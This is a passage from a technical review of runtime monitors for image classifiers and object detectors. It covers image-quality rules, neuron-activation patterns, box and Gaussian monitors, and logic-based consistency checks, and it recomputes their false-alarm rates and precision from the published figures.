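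The largest-bin rule, which had scored below random with one threshold, has the highest F1 for sharpness, 0.991. With 406 images, its precision and recall fit only one set of counts, which in the terms used here is three false alarms, four misses and no correct alarms. The other 399 images count as correct acceptances, although only 348 had a sharpness grade of 3 or more. At least 51 blurred images were therefore counted as correctly accepted. Only 30 images had grade 2, the one bad grade next to the warning zone, so the scoring seems to have been more lenient than the stated tolerance.

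The same calculation shows that the rule on the largest dark area, scored on usability, raised one correct alarm and four false ones and missed 38 images. Its recall was therefore 2.6% and its precision 20%, although its published F1 was 0.945.

Nearly every rule reached a perfect F1 for exposure. The exposure scale has only three grades, so a rule that rated every image as a warning would never be more than one grade off. Ingibergsson and colleagues recognised this and set the exposure results aside. They also warned that their dataset was too small and too skewed towards good images to support definite conclusions.

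To check for overfitting, thresholds for two rules were chosen on a random half of the images and tested on the other half, and this was repeated 200 times. The average F1 on the test halves was within about 0.01 of the average on the training halves. This is weak evidence, since F1 would be just as stable for a monitor that accepts nearly everything.

### Setting limits by their effect on the model

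The farm-camera thresholds came from human opinions of the images. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, set limits by measuring how much each kind of degradation harms the monitored model. Their method has seven steps:

1. Identify factors that could harm the model, such as blur and noise, and write functions that simulate them.
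2. Apply these functions to a clean dataset in every combination of chosen strengths.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on each degraded dataset.
4. Label each dataset with a safety level, using accuracy limits from the system's safety analysis.
5. Combine the labelled datasets and divide them into training and test data.
6. Train a monitor to predict the safety level from an image.
7. Test the monitor.

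The monitor is a neural network, so an engineer cannot read its rule as they could read a histogram check. However, the accuracy limits are explicit and concern something that matters for the vehicle's operation.

In the 2024 experiment, the monitored model was a classifier for seven German speed limit signs, with an accuracy of 98% on clean images. Vardal and colleagues took 4,110 test images and applied every combination of five haze strengths and five blur strengths, which gave 25 datasets with 102,750 images in total. For haze, they mixed each pixel x with a haze colour C, as (1 − ε)x + εC, so a larger ε hid more of the sign. For blur, they replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

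They assumed that the vehicle could drive normally when the classifier's accuracy was at least 70%, had to limit its speed when accuracy was between 40% and 70%, and had to stop or hand over control when it was below 40%. Accuracy was in the normal range on 15 datasets, the middle range on seven and the lowest range on three. The monitor predicted the correct range for 92% of test images, while always predicting "normal" would have been correct for about 60%.

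Given that accuracy, the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 13%, depending on how many of the errors were warnings on images from the normal range. The test was also fairly easy. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images within each safety level before splitting them into training and test data, so both sets could include versions of the same photograph and the same fixed strengths of haze and blur.

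The labels are assigned to whole datasets, so they are a poor guide to single images. If the classifier is right on 65% of the images in a dataset, every image in it gets the middle label, including those it classifies correctly. Vardal and colleagues note that different accuracy limits could lead to more missed hazards or more false warnings, and that operators may ignore or switch off a monitor that warns too often.

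More recent work confirms that the effect of an image fault depends on the type of fault and on the task. In road tests for *VALISENS* (2025), a driving system with several sensors, an object detector's F1 fell from 0.74 with a clear lens to 0.59 with a broken lens and 0.34 with a lens partly covered by a leaf. *Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents* (2026) tested a monitor that can switch off each output of a satellite image model separately. As blur increased, the monitor switched off water and ice first, clouds next, and land and cloud shadow last, but it never switched off cloud shadow over water. A single blur limit for the whole model would have rejected some outputs too early or others too late.

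### Checking the operational design domain from the image

A system's operational design domain usually includes conditions that sensors other than the camera can measure. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, used a drone to test software that looks for people on an air taxi's landing pad. They required an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of at most 10 m/s, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, and a position inside a permitted area. Each limit affects the picture. For example, people look smaller from higher up, and faster flight causes motion blur.

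Other conditions have to be checked in the image itself, and Torens and colleagues measured four properties, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, which tends to be low in haze.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread, as a substitute for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with value i, it is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8.
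- Edge amount is the share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after a Laplace filter, which highlights sudden changes in brightness.

Torens and colleagues applied two kinds of limit to these properties. Fixed limits removed extreme cases, such as very dark or badly blurred images. Limits based on the training data removed images unlike those the model had learned from. They set these second limits by fitting a curve to each property's distribution over the training images and cutting off the ends, where there was too little data to trust the model.

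A monitor that rejects an image when any of the four properties is outside its limits accumulates false alarms from all four. The alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, a single measure of how far an image lies from the training average that accounts for properties that tend to change together. It still needs a cutoff, and Torens and colleagues describe choosing one as a trade-off between the model's performance on accepted images and how often the system is available.

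*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used the same four properties with 1% limits on runway images. Of all test images, 15% were rejected by the monitor although the runway detector had been right about them. On images just like the training set, four such limits should reject about 8% at most, even if each cuts off 1% at both ends. The test images came from different runways, which probably explains much of the difference.

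### Why fixed limits misfire

Image quality is only loosely related to whether a model's output is correct. A night scene can violate a brightness rule even if the model was trained on thousands of night scenes. A bare concrete landing pad has few edges and low entropy, so a rule whose limits were set using city streets can flag it as blurred. Histogram rules also don't use pixel positions, so shuffling all the pixels in a photograph would destroy the picture without changing its histogram.

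Image rules also miss objects absent from the model's training data, because a sharp, well-lit photograph of an unfamiliar object breaks none of them. The decorative roadside board that a traffic sign system misclassified as a direction sign would probably have passed all six farm-camera rules. On novel objects in good images, recall is therefore about the same as the false positive rate on ordinary images of similar quality. Tightening the limits raises both, so precision stays close to the base rate of novel objects.

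*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026), a preprint on driver assistance cameras, found a loose connection between image quality and an object detector's accuracy. Across different degradations, three standard image-quality scores had correlations of 0.59 to 0.73 with accuracy, and none gave a warning before the detector failed. Aher's own monitor, a trained network, estimates the severity of twelve kinds of degradation and combines the estimates into a health score using weights chosen in advance. Severe cases of all twelve triggered a warning, but only seven ever reduced the detector's accuracy by the 20% that counted as failure. Warnings for the other five (defocus, glare, darkened corners, sensor noise and exposure shifts) were correct about the image's quality, but would count as false alarms if the aim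 was to predict failure.

The weights cause some of these warnings to trigger at low severity. If a covered lens is the only fault, the health score falls below the warning level of 0.8 at an estimated severity of 11%. If darkened corners are the only fault, it falls below that level at 25%.

### A lens-cover monitor with measured false alarm rates

A rule-based monitor can avoid fixed limits by comparing each frame with recent frames from the same camera. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, built such a monitor for surveillance cameras. As its reference, it stores the average brightness and texture of the last 12 clean frames, where texture means the typical difference between neighbouring pixels. Frames that raise an alarm are never added, so a lens that stays covered cannot gradually shift the reference.

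An alarm for a covered lens requires three conditions at once: texture must fall below 45% of the reference, average brightness must change by 20 to 45 levels out of 255, and the new average must lie between 60 and 120. Requiring all three reduces false alarms. A further check cancels the alarm if the change looks like new lighting on a scene that is still visible.

Ma and colleagues compared the monitor with simpler rules on 320 generated video sequences. Half showed a covered lens or a sudden change of scene, and the other half showed normal video or a change in lighting. The last column gives the precision calculated from the formula at a base rate of 1%.

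| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness jump | 33.1% | 3.8% | 0.484 | 8.1% |
| Texture loss | 63.7% | 5.0% | 0.756 | 11.4% |
| Edge loss | 66.2% | 6.9% | 0.765 | 8.8% |
| Frame difference | 99.4% | 65.6% | 0.750 | 1.5% |
| Histogram difference | 100% | 57.5% | 0.777 | 1.7% |
| Combined monitor | 71.3% | 6.9% | 0.800 | 9.5% |

The frame and histogram rules caught nearly everything but also raised an alarm on every change in lighting, while the combined monitor raised one on only 10% of these changes. The combined monitor's F1 is barely higher than that of the histogram rule, but at a base rate of 1% its precision would be more than five times as high. For covered lenses alone, texture loss caught 96.3%, against 93.8% for the combined monitor, and had fewer false alarms.

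Ma and colleagues also tested an optional rule that ignores scene changes for a short time after a sudden jump in brightness. In a separate set of generated sequences, removing the rule raised false alarms on rapid brightness changes from 21.7% to 76.7%. But the rule can also disable the main scene-change alarm by accident, if the smallest jump that would trigger the alarm also starts the waiting period.

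In 9.09 hours of public video without tampering, the monitor raised no false alarms. With so little footage, the true rate could still be as high as 0.33 an hour, or about eight a day for each camera.

The narrow conditions greatly reduce recall on other kinds of tampering. On a public dataset of real video with simulated tampering, the monitor flagged 2.8% of tampered frames on one camera at a false positive rate of 4.9%, which is worse than raising alarms at random. Most of the events involved a moved or defocused camera, which the rules do not cover. Recall was 40.9% on the 22 events the rules were designed for.

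Limits chosen for a 5% false positive rate on one camera in that dataset did not transfer reliably to the other. A learned classifier had the same problem. It reached 89% recall at a 4.9% false positive rate on the camera that supplied its training data, but on the other camera no threshold gave any recall at a false positive rate of 5% or less.

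## Rules on the network's internal activations

Rules on activations can catch unfamiliar objects that image rules miss, because such objects often produce neuron values that no training image produced. But many ordinary images also produce new values, so an activation monitor has to accept some new values to limit false alarms. Accepting more of them causes it to miss more unfamiliar objects.

### On/off patterns

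Many networks apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit) to each neuron, which replaces negative values with zero. Recording each neuron in a layer as 1 if its value is above zero and 0 otherwise gives a pattern of ones and zeros for each image. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor from these patterns. They ran the training images through the trained network and stored, for each class, the patterns that correctly classified images produced in a layer near the output. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if the new image's pattern isn't among those stored for the predicted class.

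An engineer can make the monitor less strict by setting a tolerance γ on the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two patterns differ. Suppose a class has one stored pattern for three neurons, 001. With γ = 0, the monitor rejects the other seven possible patterns. With γ = 1, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000, and with γ = 2 it accepts everything except 110. In larger layers, the same tolerance covers a far smaller share of the possible patterns. Forty neurons have about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, and γ = 2 adds only 820 around each stored one.

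In 2018, Cheng and colleagues tested this on a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The classifier got 119 of 10,000 validation images wrong. Every image was in-distribution, and the positive cases are the misclassified images, so the test measures out-of-model-scope detection. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tolerance γ | Correct alarms | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
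|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 684 | 68.9% | 6.9% | 10.7% | 0.185 |
| 1 | 44 | 157 | 37.0% | 1.6% | 21.9% | 0.275 |
| 2 | 19 | 41 | 16.0% | 0.4% | 31.7% | 0.212 |

Raising the tolerance γ from 0 to 2 removed 94% of the false alarms but also 77% of the correct ones. The trade-off was much better for a stop sign monitor that used 21 of a layer's 84 neurons. Its percentages imply a set of at least 240 images. If the set had exactly 240, raising γ from 0 to 3 cut false alarms from 71 to 5 and correct alarms only from 8 to 6. There were so few errors to catch that one or two images could change the result considerably.

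An on/off pattern doesn't record how strongly a neuron responds. Values of 0.01 and 9 both count as on, so the monitor can miss an abnormally strong response. A barely visible change in the image can also lower a value from 0.01 to −0.01, which switches the neuron to off and can cause a false alarm.

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) addressed these flips when building the monitor. For each training image, his method calculates the range of values each neuron could take if the image, or the features in an earlier layer, changed by at most a chosen amount Δ. Suppose three neurons have values 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5 before the ReLU, and the change can move each by up to 0.2. The second neuron could then be on or off, so the monitor stores both 110 and 100. A Hamming tolerance of 1 would also have added 010 and 111, which the change cannot produce.

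The method guarantees that an input within Δ of a training image will not raise an alarm, but an ordinary photograph farther than Δ from every training image may still raise one. Because the ranges are worst-case estimates, the monitor may also accept patterns that no small change to a training image would produce, which can reduce recall but not improve it.

Cheng also describes a version with two bits per neuron, which records how strong the response is by dividing the neuron's values into four intervals. But as Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial, the Hamming distance then no longer reflects how far apart two values are. If the codes from lowest to highest are 00, 01, 10 and 11, moving from the second interval to the third changes two bits, while moving from the second to the fourth changes only one.

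### Box monitors

A box monitor stores the range of each neuron's values rather than on/off patterns. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build these ranges separately for each class from the correctly classified training images. They group similar sets of values into clusters and record one range per neuron for each cluster. Each cluster's ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if the new image's values lie outside every box for the predicted class.

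In their example, five training images of one class give two neurons the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). With a single cluster, the box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A new image of the same class with the values (0.03, 0.35) passes, but one with (0.05, 0.33) raises a false alarm because its first value is just above 0.04, the largest in training.

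Boxes need little storage and computation, since each one stores two numbers per neuron and takes two comparisons per neuron to check. On/off monitors usually store their patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a large set of bit strings. The 2018 study puts the diagram's practical limit at around 200 neurons, and Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory with 84 neurons. More recent versions avoid the diagram by comparing patterns in parallel on a graphics processor.

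### Why new normal images fall outside the boxes

A box built from the training data accepts every image used to build it, but a new normal image may have a value more extreme than any in the training data. If a neuron's values vary continuously and the new image comes from the same distribution as the n training images, its value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. The chance that it is the smallest or the largest is therefore 2 / (n + 1).

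This chance is small for one neuron, but it adds up over a layer, as with any monitor that checks many conditions. Up to 1.3% of normal images would fall outside a single box with 6,000 training images per class and 40 neurons, and up to 17% with 1,000 images and 84 neurons. The real rate can exceed these limits because the network has adapted to its training images and may respond differently to new ones.

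Henzinger and colleagues distinguish false alarms just outside a box, which a wider box can prevent, from those far outside, which indicate missing training data. To imitate a monitor with enough data, they also built boxes from the test images of the known classes. This necessarily removed all false alarms, since the boxes now contained those images, but the monitor still usually caught nearly as many images of unknown classes as before. On those benchmarks, more data from the known classes could therefore have removed many false alarms with little loss of recall.

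Widening the boxes takes less work than collecting data. In a test on MNIST with five known and five unknown digits, widening each box by 9% was enough to remove every false alarm. That figure comes from the same test images, so new images could still cause a few false alarms. With many neurons, widening also adds a lot of space: a 9% increase in each of 40 ranges makes the box about 31 times as large. The monitor will miss any abnormal input whose activations fall in the added space.

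Widening a narrow range by a percentage also adds very little to it. In the two-neuron example, the first range is 0.04 wide and would have to grow by 50% to include 0.05. A fixed margin of 0.01 at each end would also include it.

### Empty space inside a large box

A box monitor misses an abnormal input whose values lie inside a box for the predicted class. This is more likely when one box covers several clusters. Suppose the training images of a class fall into two groups, one with the values of two neurons both between 1 and 2, and the other with both between 5 and 6. A single box covering both groups runs from 1 to 6 for each neuron. It accepts (3.5, 3.5) and (1.5, 5.5), although no training image was near either point.

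Two smaller boxes would reject both and cover 8% of the large box's area. With ten neurons arranged in the same way, they would cover about one five-millionth of its volume. But each small box contains fewer training images, so its recorded ranges are less reliable. If 6,000 images are split evenly among ten boxes, the chance that a new image falls outside the recorded range rises about tenfold for each neuron. Clustering therefore reduces misses but increases false alarms, unless the engineer also widens the boxes.

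Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, also cluster the activations before drawing the boxes. How finely they cluster determines how much empty space the boxes contain. They considered more complicated shapes, but chose boxes after a preliminary study, partly because boxes take little memory to store and little computation to check and adjust.

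Henzinger and colleagues also tested balls and octagons in place of boxes on MNIST. Balls were too coarse because a ball has the same radius for every neuron, while neurons have different ranges. Octagons are tighter than boxes because they add limits on pairs of neurons, so they can catch more out-of-distribution inputs but also raise more false alarms. Boxes on four layers caught more than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The comparison somewhat favours boxes because they used more layers.

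### Gaussian intervals and a tolerance for violations

A single unusual training image can stretch a box, because the box has to include even the most extreme values. A Gaussian interval monitor instead calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activations and uses the range from μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ. If the activations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie in this range, and rare extremes hardly affect the range.

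If such a monitor had 40 independent neurons and raised an alarm whenever any of them was out of range, it would raise a false alarm on 87% of normal images. The monitor therefore counts the neurons that are out of range and raises an alarm only when the count exceeds a limit. With a limit of five, the false alarm rate would be 1.4%. Real neurons are correlated, so engineers set the limit from data.

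In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues applied this method to PolyYolo, a network that locates and labels objects in street scenes. A frame can contain many classes at once, so they used one range per neuron for the whole image instead of one per class. They calculated the ranges from 500 images from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, and used another 100 to choose the alarm limit, aiming for a false positive rate of about 5%. Each figure below comes from 100 test images.

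| Input | Last leaky ReLU layer | Last batch normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|
| *Normal images (false positive rate)* | 3% | 6% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7% | 9% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91% | 92% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise, both strengths | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial attack, strength 0.02 | 65% | 61% |
| Adversarial attack, strength 0.04 | 92% | 89% |
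| Adversarial attack, strength 0.06 | 100% | 100% |
| Street images from KITTI or A2D2 | 100% | 100% |

The monitor caught strong disturbances but hardly reacted to the weakest noise, even though that noise already made PolyYolo miss many objects. The detector still found large ones. The perfect recall on KITTI and A2D2 is harder to interpret, because KITTI also shows a German city from a moving car and the monitor may be responding to a different camera. If PolyYolo still works on those images, an engineer might consider the alarms false.

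Three false alarms in 100 normal images are compatible with a true false-alarm rate between 0.6% and 8.5%. If the true rate were 3%, recall were perfect, and one frame in 100 were OOD, precision would be 25%.

### Clusters compared at the same false positive rate

A remedy is easier to judge when the false positive rate stays fixed. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) added clusters to the Gaussian monitor for image classifiers. They set every monitor to raise an alarm on 10% of correctly classified normal images. They wanted to catch wrong predictions, so they left out unfamiliar images that the classifier got right. The table shows recall for a CIFAR-10 classifier and a German traffic sign classifier.

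| Monitor | Misclassified CIFAR-10 images | Objects from CIFAR-100 | Misclassified traffic signs | Signs from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer, no clusters | 5.2% | 3.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Last hidden layer, three clusters | 21.7% | 20.0% | 49.9% | 62.8% |
| Second-to-last hidden layer, no clusters | 10.8% | 8.0% | 41.1% | 49.1% |

Random alarms at this false positive rate would have a recall of 10%. On CIFAR-10, the monitor on the last hidden layer had a lower recall than that without clusters, so it was more likely to reject a correct prediction than a wrong one. Clusters raised its recall to only about 20%. At that recall, if 1% of predictions were wrong, about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

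Clusters help because they capture some of the relationships between neurons. A multivariate Gaussian captures these relationships directly, using the Mahalanobis distance. Without clusters, the Gaussian caught 24.2% of the misclassified CIFAR-10 images and did better than the clustered ranges in six of the eleven tests. Adding three clusters lowered its recall in every test, and on CIFAR-10 it fell to 16.2%. Clustering is useful for rules that check each neuron separately, but it can lower the recall of a monitor that already accounts for correlations.

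### Which layers and neurons to monitor

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor can check several layers and accept an image only if every layer's values are inside their boxes. Checking more layers can only add alarms, and on MNIST most of the added alarms were correct. Extra layers helped most when the network had been trained on only a few digits, while the last hidden layer alone was good enough when it had been trained on most of them.

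Monitoring fewer neurons removes conditions that could fail and saves computation. A common method keeps the neurons with the strongest influence on the predicted class, measured by how much the output changes when the neuron's value changes slightly. In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues tried this with their clustered monitor on CIFAR-10, again at a fixed false positive rate of 10%. Average recall over eleven kinds of wrong prediction was 23.4% with all neurons, 18.7% with three quarters, 21.3% with half and 21.1% with one quarter. Using a quarter of the neurons instead of all of them lowered recall by only 2.3 percentage points. Recall was lowest with three quarters, which suggests that some of these differences are due to chance.

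### Box monitors for object detectors

Most of these experiments used small images with one object each, but *BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) built box monitors for Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies each one. For each detected object, the monitor checks 1,024 neuron values against the boxes for the predicted class. *BAM* groups training objects into clusters of roughly 100 to 300, which can produce thousands of boxes per class.

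With so many neurons and so few objects per box, almost every normal object would fall outside a tight box. Wu and colleagues therefore widen the boxes until they contain 95% of normal objects, adding the closest rejected objects first. They measure an object's distance from its nearest box by adding up how far each neuron is out of range.

They compared BAM with VOS, which retrains the detector with artificial outliers. Each detector was trained on driving images from either BDD100K or KITTI, and the unfamiliar objects came from three general photograph collections. The table gives recall at a 5% false positive rate, converted from their reported miss rates, with VOS first and BAM second.

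| Training data and network | MS-COCO | OpenImages | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, ResNet-50 | 51.1% / 62.2% | 58.2% / 68.8% | 46.4% / 52.4% |
| BDD100K, ResNet-101 | 62.7% / 76.6% | 78.7% / 91.5% | 54.3% / 67.5% |
| BDD100K, RegNetX | 57.1% / 61.1% | 65.8% / 73.3% | 53.2% / 52.3% |
| KITTI, ResNet-50 | 84.0% / 96.3% | 92.5% / 98.4% | 81.0% / 94.8% |
| KITTI, ResNet-101 | 93.9% / 95.8% | 97.6% / 97.5% | 85.5% / 91.0% |
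| KITTI, RegNetX | 87.5% / 92.5% | 94.5% / 94.9% | 85.1% / 90.1% |

BAM had the higher recall in 16 of the 18 comparisons and required no retraining. Changing the cluster size within the range tested or moving the monitor to the previous layer made little difference to recall, which depended much more on the training data. The detectors were also far more accurate on KITTI than on BDD100K, so their activations may have separated the classes more clearly on KITTI.

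The 5% false alarm rate is per object, so the rate per frame is higher. If a frame contains ten normal objects and their errors are independent, about 40% of frames will have at least one false alarm. A vehicle that braked for each of them would stop too often to be practical. An engineer would need a much lower rate per object, or a fallback that ignores only the suspect object.

### Combining rules extracted from neurons

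Feature-guided analysis extracts short rules that link neuron values to one human-readable property, such as a straight line in a digit, whereas boxes and intervals describe everything a layer normally does. It records a layer's values for many labelled images and trains a decision tree to predict the property from them. Each branch compares one neuron's value with a limit, so every path to a leaf is a rule. One rule might be that the property is present if neuron 31 is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94.

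These rules are often precise but apply to only some of the images with the property. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) increases recall by joining several rules with "or". A positive here is an image with the property, not an input that a monitor should reject. An image follows only one path through a tree, so two rules never apply to the same image and their recalls add up. In the paper's illustration, one rule finds 2,900 of the 4,000 images with the property and makes 31 false detections. Another finds the remaining 1,100 and makes 221 false detections. Together they have a recall of 100% and a precision of 94.1%.

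The March 2026 study compared the best single rule with the ten rules that had the highest recall on the training data. It used MNIST and two networks that classify tissue images of lymphoma, a blood cancer. The results are averages over all the properties tested.

| Network | Recall, one rule | Recall, ten rules | Precision, one rule | Precision, ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59.6% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
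| Lymphoma, first network | 53.9% | 84.7% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Lymphoma, second network | 88.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.2% |

The loss of precision that Formica and colleagues call negligible looks larger as a count of errors. For the digit 7, the single rule found 526 of the 1,028 sevens in the test set with no false detections, while the ten rules found 846 with 16 false detections. The ten rules' false positive rate on the other digits was only 0.18%, but if 1% of images were sevens, their precision would fall to about 82%. For one type of lymphoma, precision fell from 99.6% to 93.5% even on the test set.

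Longer combinations are also harder to read. On MNIST, the best single rule had about 20 conditions on average, and raising recall on the training data to 95% took about 780 conditions, which are harder to review than a brightness limit. The lymphoma test was also easier than real use, because it included only image patches that an existing network had classified with more than 95% confidence. In earlier work on YOLOv4-Tiny, a small object detector, single rules averaged 74% precision and 32% recall.

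Formica and colleagues did not test the rules on OOD inputs, but their figures indicate how a monitor would perform if it used the rules to confirm predictions. If the monitor rejected a prediction of "7" whenever none of the rules for that digit applied, every seven that matched no rule would raise a false alarm. Using ten rules instead of one would lower the false positive rate from about 49% to 18%, but the monitor would also accept more of the images wrongly classified as sevens.

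## Rules that check whether predictions are consistent

A rule on predictions can express a fact that people know, such as that stop signs are red. Many of its false alarms occur when the concept detectors misidentify colours or shapes in the image.

### Checking a sign against its colour and shape

The detector LogicOOD (Kirchheim et al., 2024) uses three networks to predict the type, colour and shape of German traffic signs, one for each attribute. Together, the three predictions form a state, such as "stop sign, red, octagon". A list of logical rules, called the knowledge base, gives each of the 43 types of sign one permitted colour and one permitted shape, so only 43 of the 1,720 possible states are valid. Nobody had to label colours and shapes by hand, because the type of sign determines both.

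If each OOD image produced a random state, the rules would reject 97.5% of them. But the three networks process the same image, so their wrong outputs are often consistent with each other. In the 2024 tests, the classifier labelled one unrelated image as a "keep left" sign with 96% confidence. The other two networks output "blue" and "circle", which match that sign, so the rules accepted the image. The classifier labelled another image as a "priority road" sign with 100% confidence, but the rules rejected it because the colour network output "red" and priority road signs are yellow.

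The rules also cannot detect when the classifier confuses signs that look alike. If it labels a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, the colour and shape still match the label.

LogicOOD therefore adds a continuous score for images that pass the rules:

score(x) = λ₁D₁(x) + λ₂D₂(x) + λ₃D₃(x) if the state is valid, and τ otherwise

Each D is the softmax outlier score of one network, each λ is a weight, and τ is the alarm threshold. An image that breaks a rule always raises an alarm, and one that passes can still raise an alarm if the networks' confidence is low.

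### Why adding rules seems harmless

Kirchheim and colleagues argue that such rules can improve a detector but never make it worse. Suppose a detector already rejects some inputs, and a new rule also rejects inputs that never occur in the training distribution, such as blue stop signs. Every alarm the rule adds is correct, so recall rises or stays the same, and the false positive rate does not change.

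This is true if the rule has no exceptions and the monitor receives the true colour and shape. In practice, the monitor receives only the networks' predictions. If the colour network predicts "blue" for an ordinary red stop sign, the predictions break the rule and the monitor raises a false alarm, which the argument does not account for.

Even accurate networks break these rules fairly often on normal images. If each of three networks is right on 98% of normal images and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.98³, or 94.1%, of them, so up to 5.9% of normal images could break a rule. The actual share depends on which network is wrong. An error in only the colour or only the shape always breaks a rule, because each type of sign has just one valid combination of colour and shape. A wrong label goes undetected if the predicted sign has the same colour and shape as the real one.

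Two of the paper's propositions together support the claim that such a system becomes less usable, but not less safe, as it grows. Adding a concept detector can never make the whole predicted state more likely to be correct (Proposition 3). If the detectors are independent and each is 98% accurate, the chance that the whole state is correct falls to 85.1% with eight detectors and 66.8% with twenty. Adding a constraint can never enlarge the set of valid states (Proposition 4).

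That claim applies only to the rules. A new concept detector also adds a term to the continuous score. If an OOD image passes the rules, this term could push its score below the alarm threshold.

### Results on signs, primates and fruit

In 2024, Kirchheim and colleagues tested LogicOOD on traffic signs, 16 kinds of primate and 33 kinds of fruit. The primate rules came from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Under these rules, for example, a gibbon is a lesser ape, a lesser ape is an ape, and an ape is not a monkey. One network predicts the species, and seven others each predict whether the animal belongs to a particular group, such as apes. Only 16 of the 2,048 possible combinations of predictions satisfy the rules. The fruit rules check only that the colour suits the fruit.

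A second version, LogicOOD+, adds a network trained on example outliers to decide whether an image shows a traffic sign, a primate or a fruit. It also adds a rule that requires the answer to be yes. The table gives false positive rates at 95% recall.

| Detector | Traffic signs | Primates | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 2.54% | 22.13% | 18.35% |
| Average score of the concept detectors, no rules | 0.99% | 14.12% | 8.58% |
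| Rules alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LogicOOD | 0.60% | 15.46% | 7.33% |
| LogicOOD+ | 0.13% | 10.89% | 0.17% |
| Best score from a single network | 1.11% | 1.74% | 0.06% |

On traffic signs, LogicOOD cut the softmax baseline's false alarms by three quarters. Most of that improvement came from averaging the scores of three networks, which lowered the false alarm rate to 0.99% without any rules. Adding the rules lowered it further to 0.60%. On primates, adding the rules made the result slightly worse than averaging alone. ViM, a score based on a network's internal features, did best on primates, with about a ninth of LogicOOD's false alarms.

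If 1% of inputs were out-of-distribution, about 62% of LogicOOD's alarms on traffic signs would be correct. On primates, only 6% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 36% of ViM's.

### How the rules alone get 100%

The rules rejected very few normal images, even though their false positive rate is 100%. The rate is that high because of how the metric treats a yes/no answer.

Rules without a continuous score give each image one of two values, depending on whether it breaks a rule. A threshold between the two values gives the only useful operating point, while a threshold below both flags every image. If the rules catch fewer than 95% of the OOD images, only the lower threshold reaches 95% recall, and its false positive rate is 100%.

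This explanation requires OOD to be the positive class. The pytorch-ood library, which Kirchheim and colleagues built on, treats OOD as positive in its metrics code (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*) and takes the false positive rate at the first point where recall is at least 95%. The published results also fit this explanation. If normal images had been the positive class, the figure for traffic signs would have been about 28%, the share of OOD images that pass the rules. The two versions of the area under the precision-recall curve need more care because an earlier release of pytorch-ood swapped their labels.

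The actual operating point on traffic signs can be worked out from the AUROC. For a yes/no detector,

AUROC = (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2

The AUROC of 86.08% means recall was 72.2 percentage points above the false positive rate. When the rules were combined with the outlier network but not the continuous score, the false positive rate was 0.13% at nearly 100% recall. Since this version includes all the original rules, those rules alone cannot have rejected more than 0.13% of normal signs.

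The rules alone therefore caught about 72% of the OOD images with almost no false alarms. If 1% of images were OOD, the rules' precision would be at least 85%, compared with 62% for LogicOOD at its higher recall. An engineer who compared the detectors only by their false positive rate at 95% recall would reject the rules, even though they are more precise.

These figures also show how adding rules can lower the false positive rate even though a rule can only add alarms. Without rules, the continuous score has to catch 95% of the OOD images to reach 95% recall. Once the rules have caught 72%, the score has to catch only about 82% of the rest, so the engineer can set a stricter threshold for alarms and reject fewer normal images. The false positive rate falls only if the engineer resets the threshold after adding the rules.

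### Why the primate rules rejected normal images

The primate rules are true by definition, so a normal image broke one only when a network was wrong. With eight networks, there were many chances for an error. Each species has only one valid set of answers to the seven yes/no questions, so a single wrong answer is enough to reject an image.

Kirchheim and colleagues found that the classifier had assigned the wrong species to 46.8% of the rejected normal images, compared with 18.6% of all normal images. A misclassified image was therefore nearly four times as likely to be rejected as a correctly classified one. In the other 53.2% of rejected normal images, the species was right but at least one of the seven group networks was wrong. The benchmark counts every rejected normal image as a false alarm, although rejecting the misclassified ones is useful to an engineer who wants to catch wrong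 predictions.

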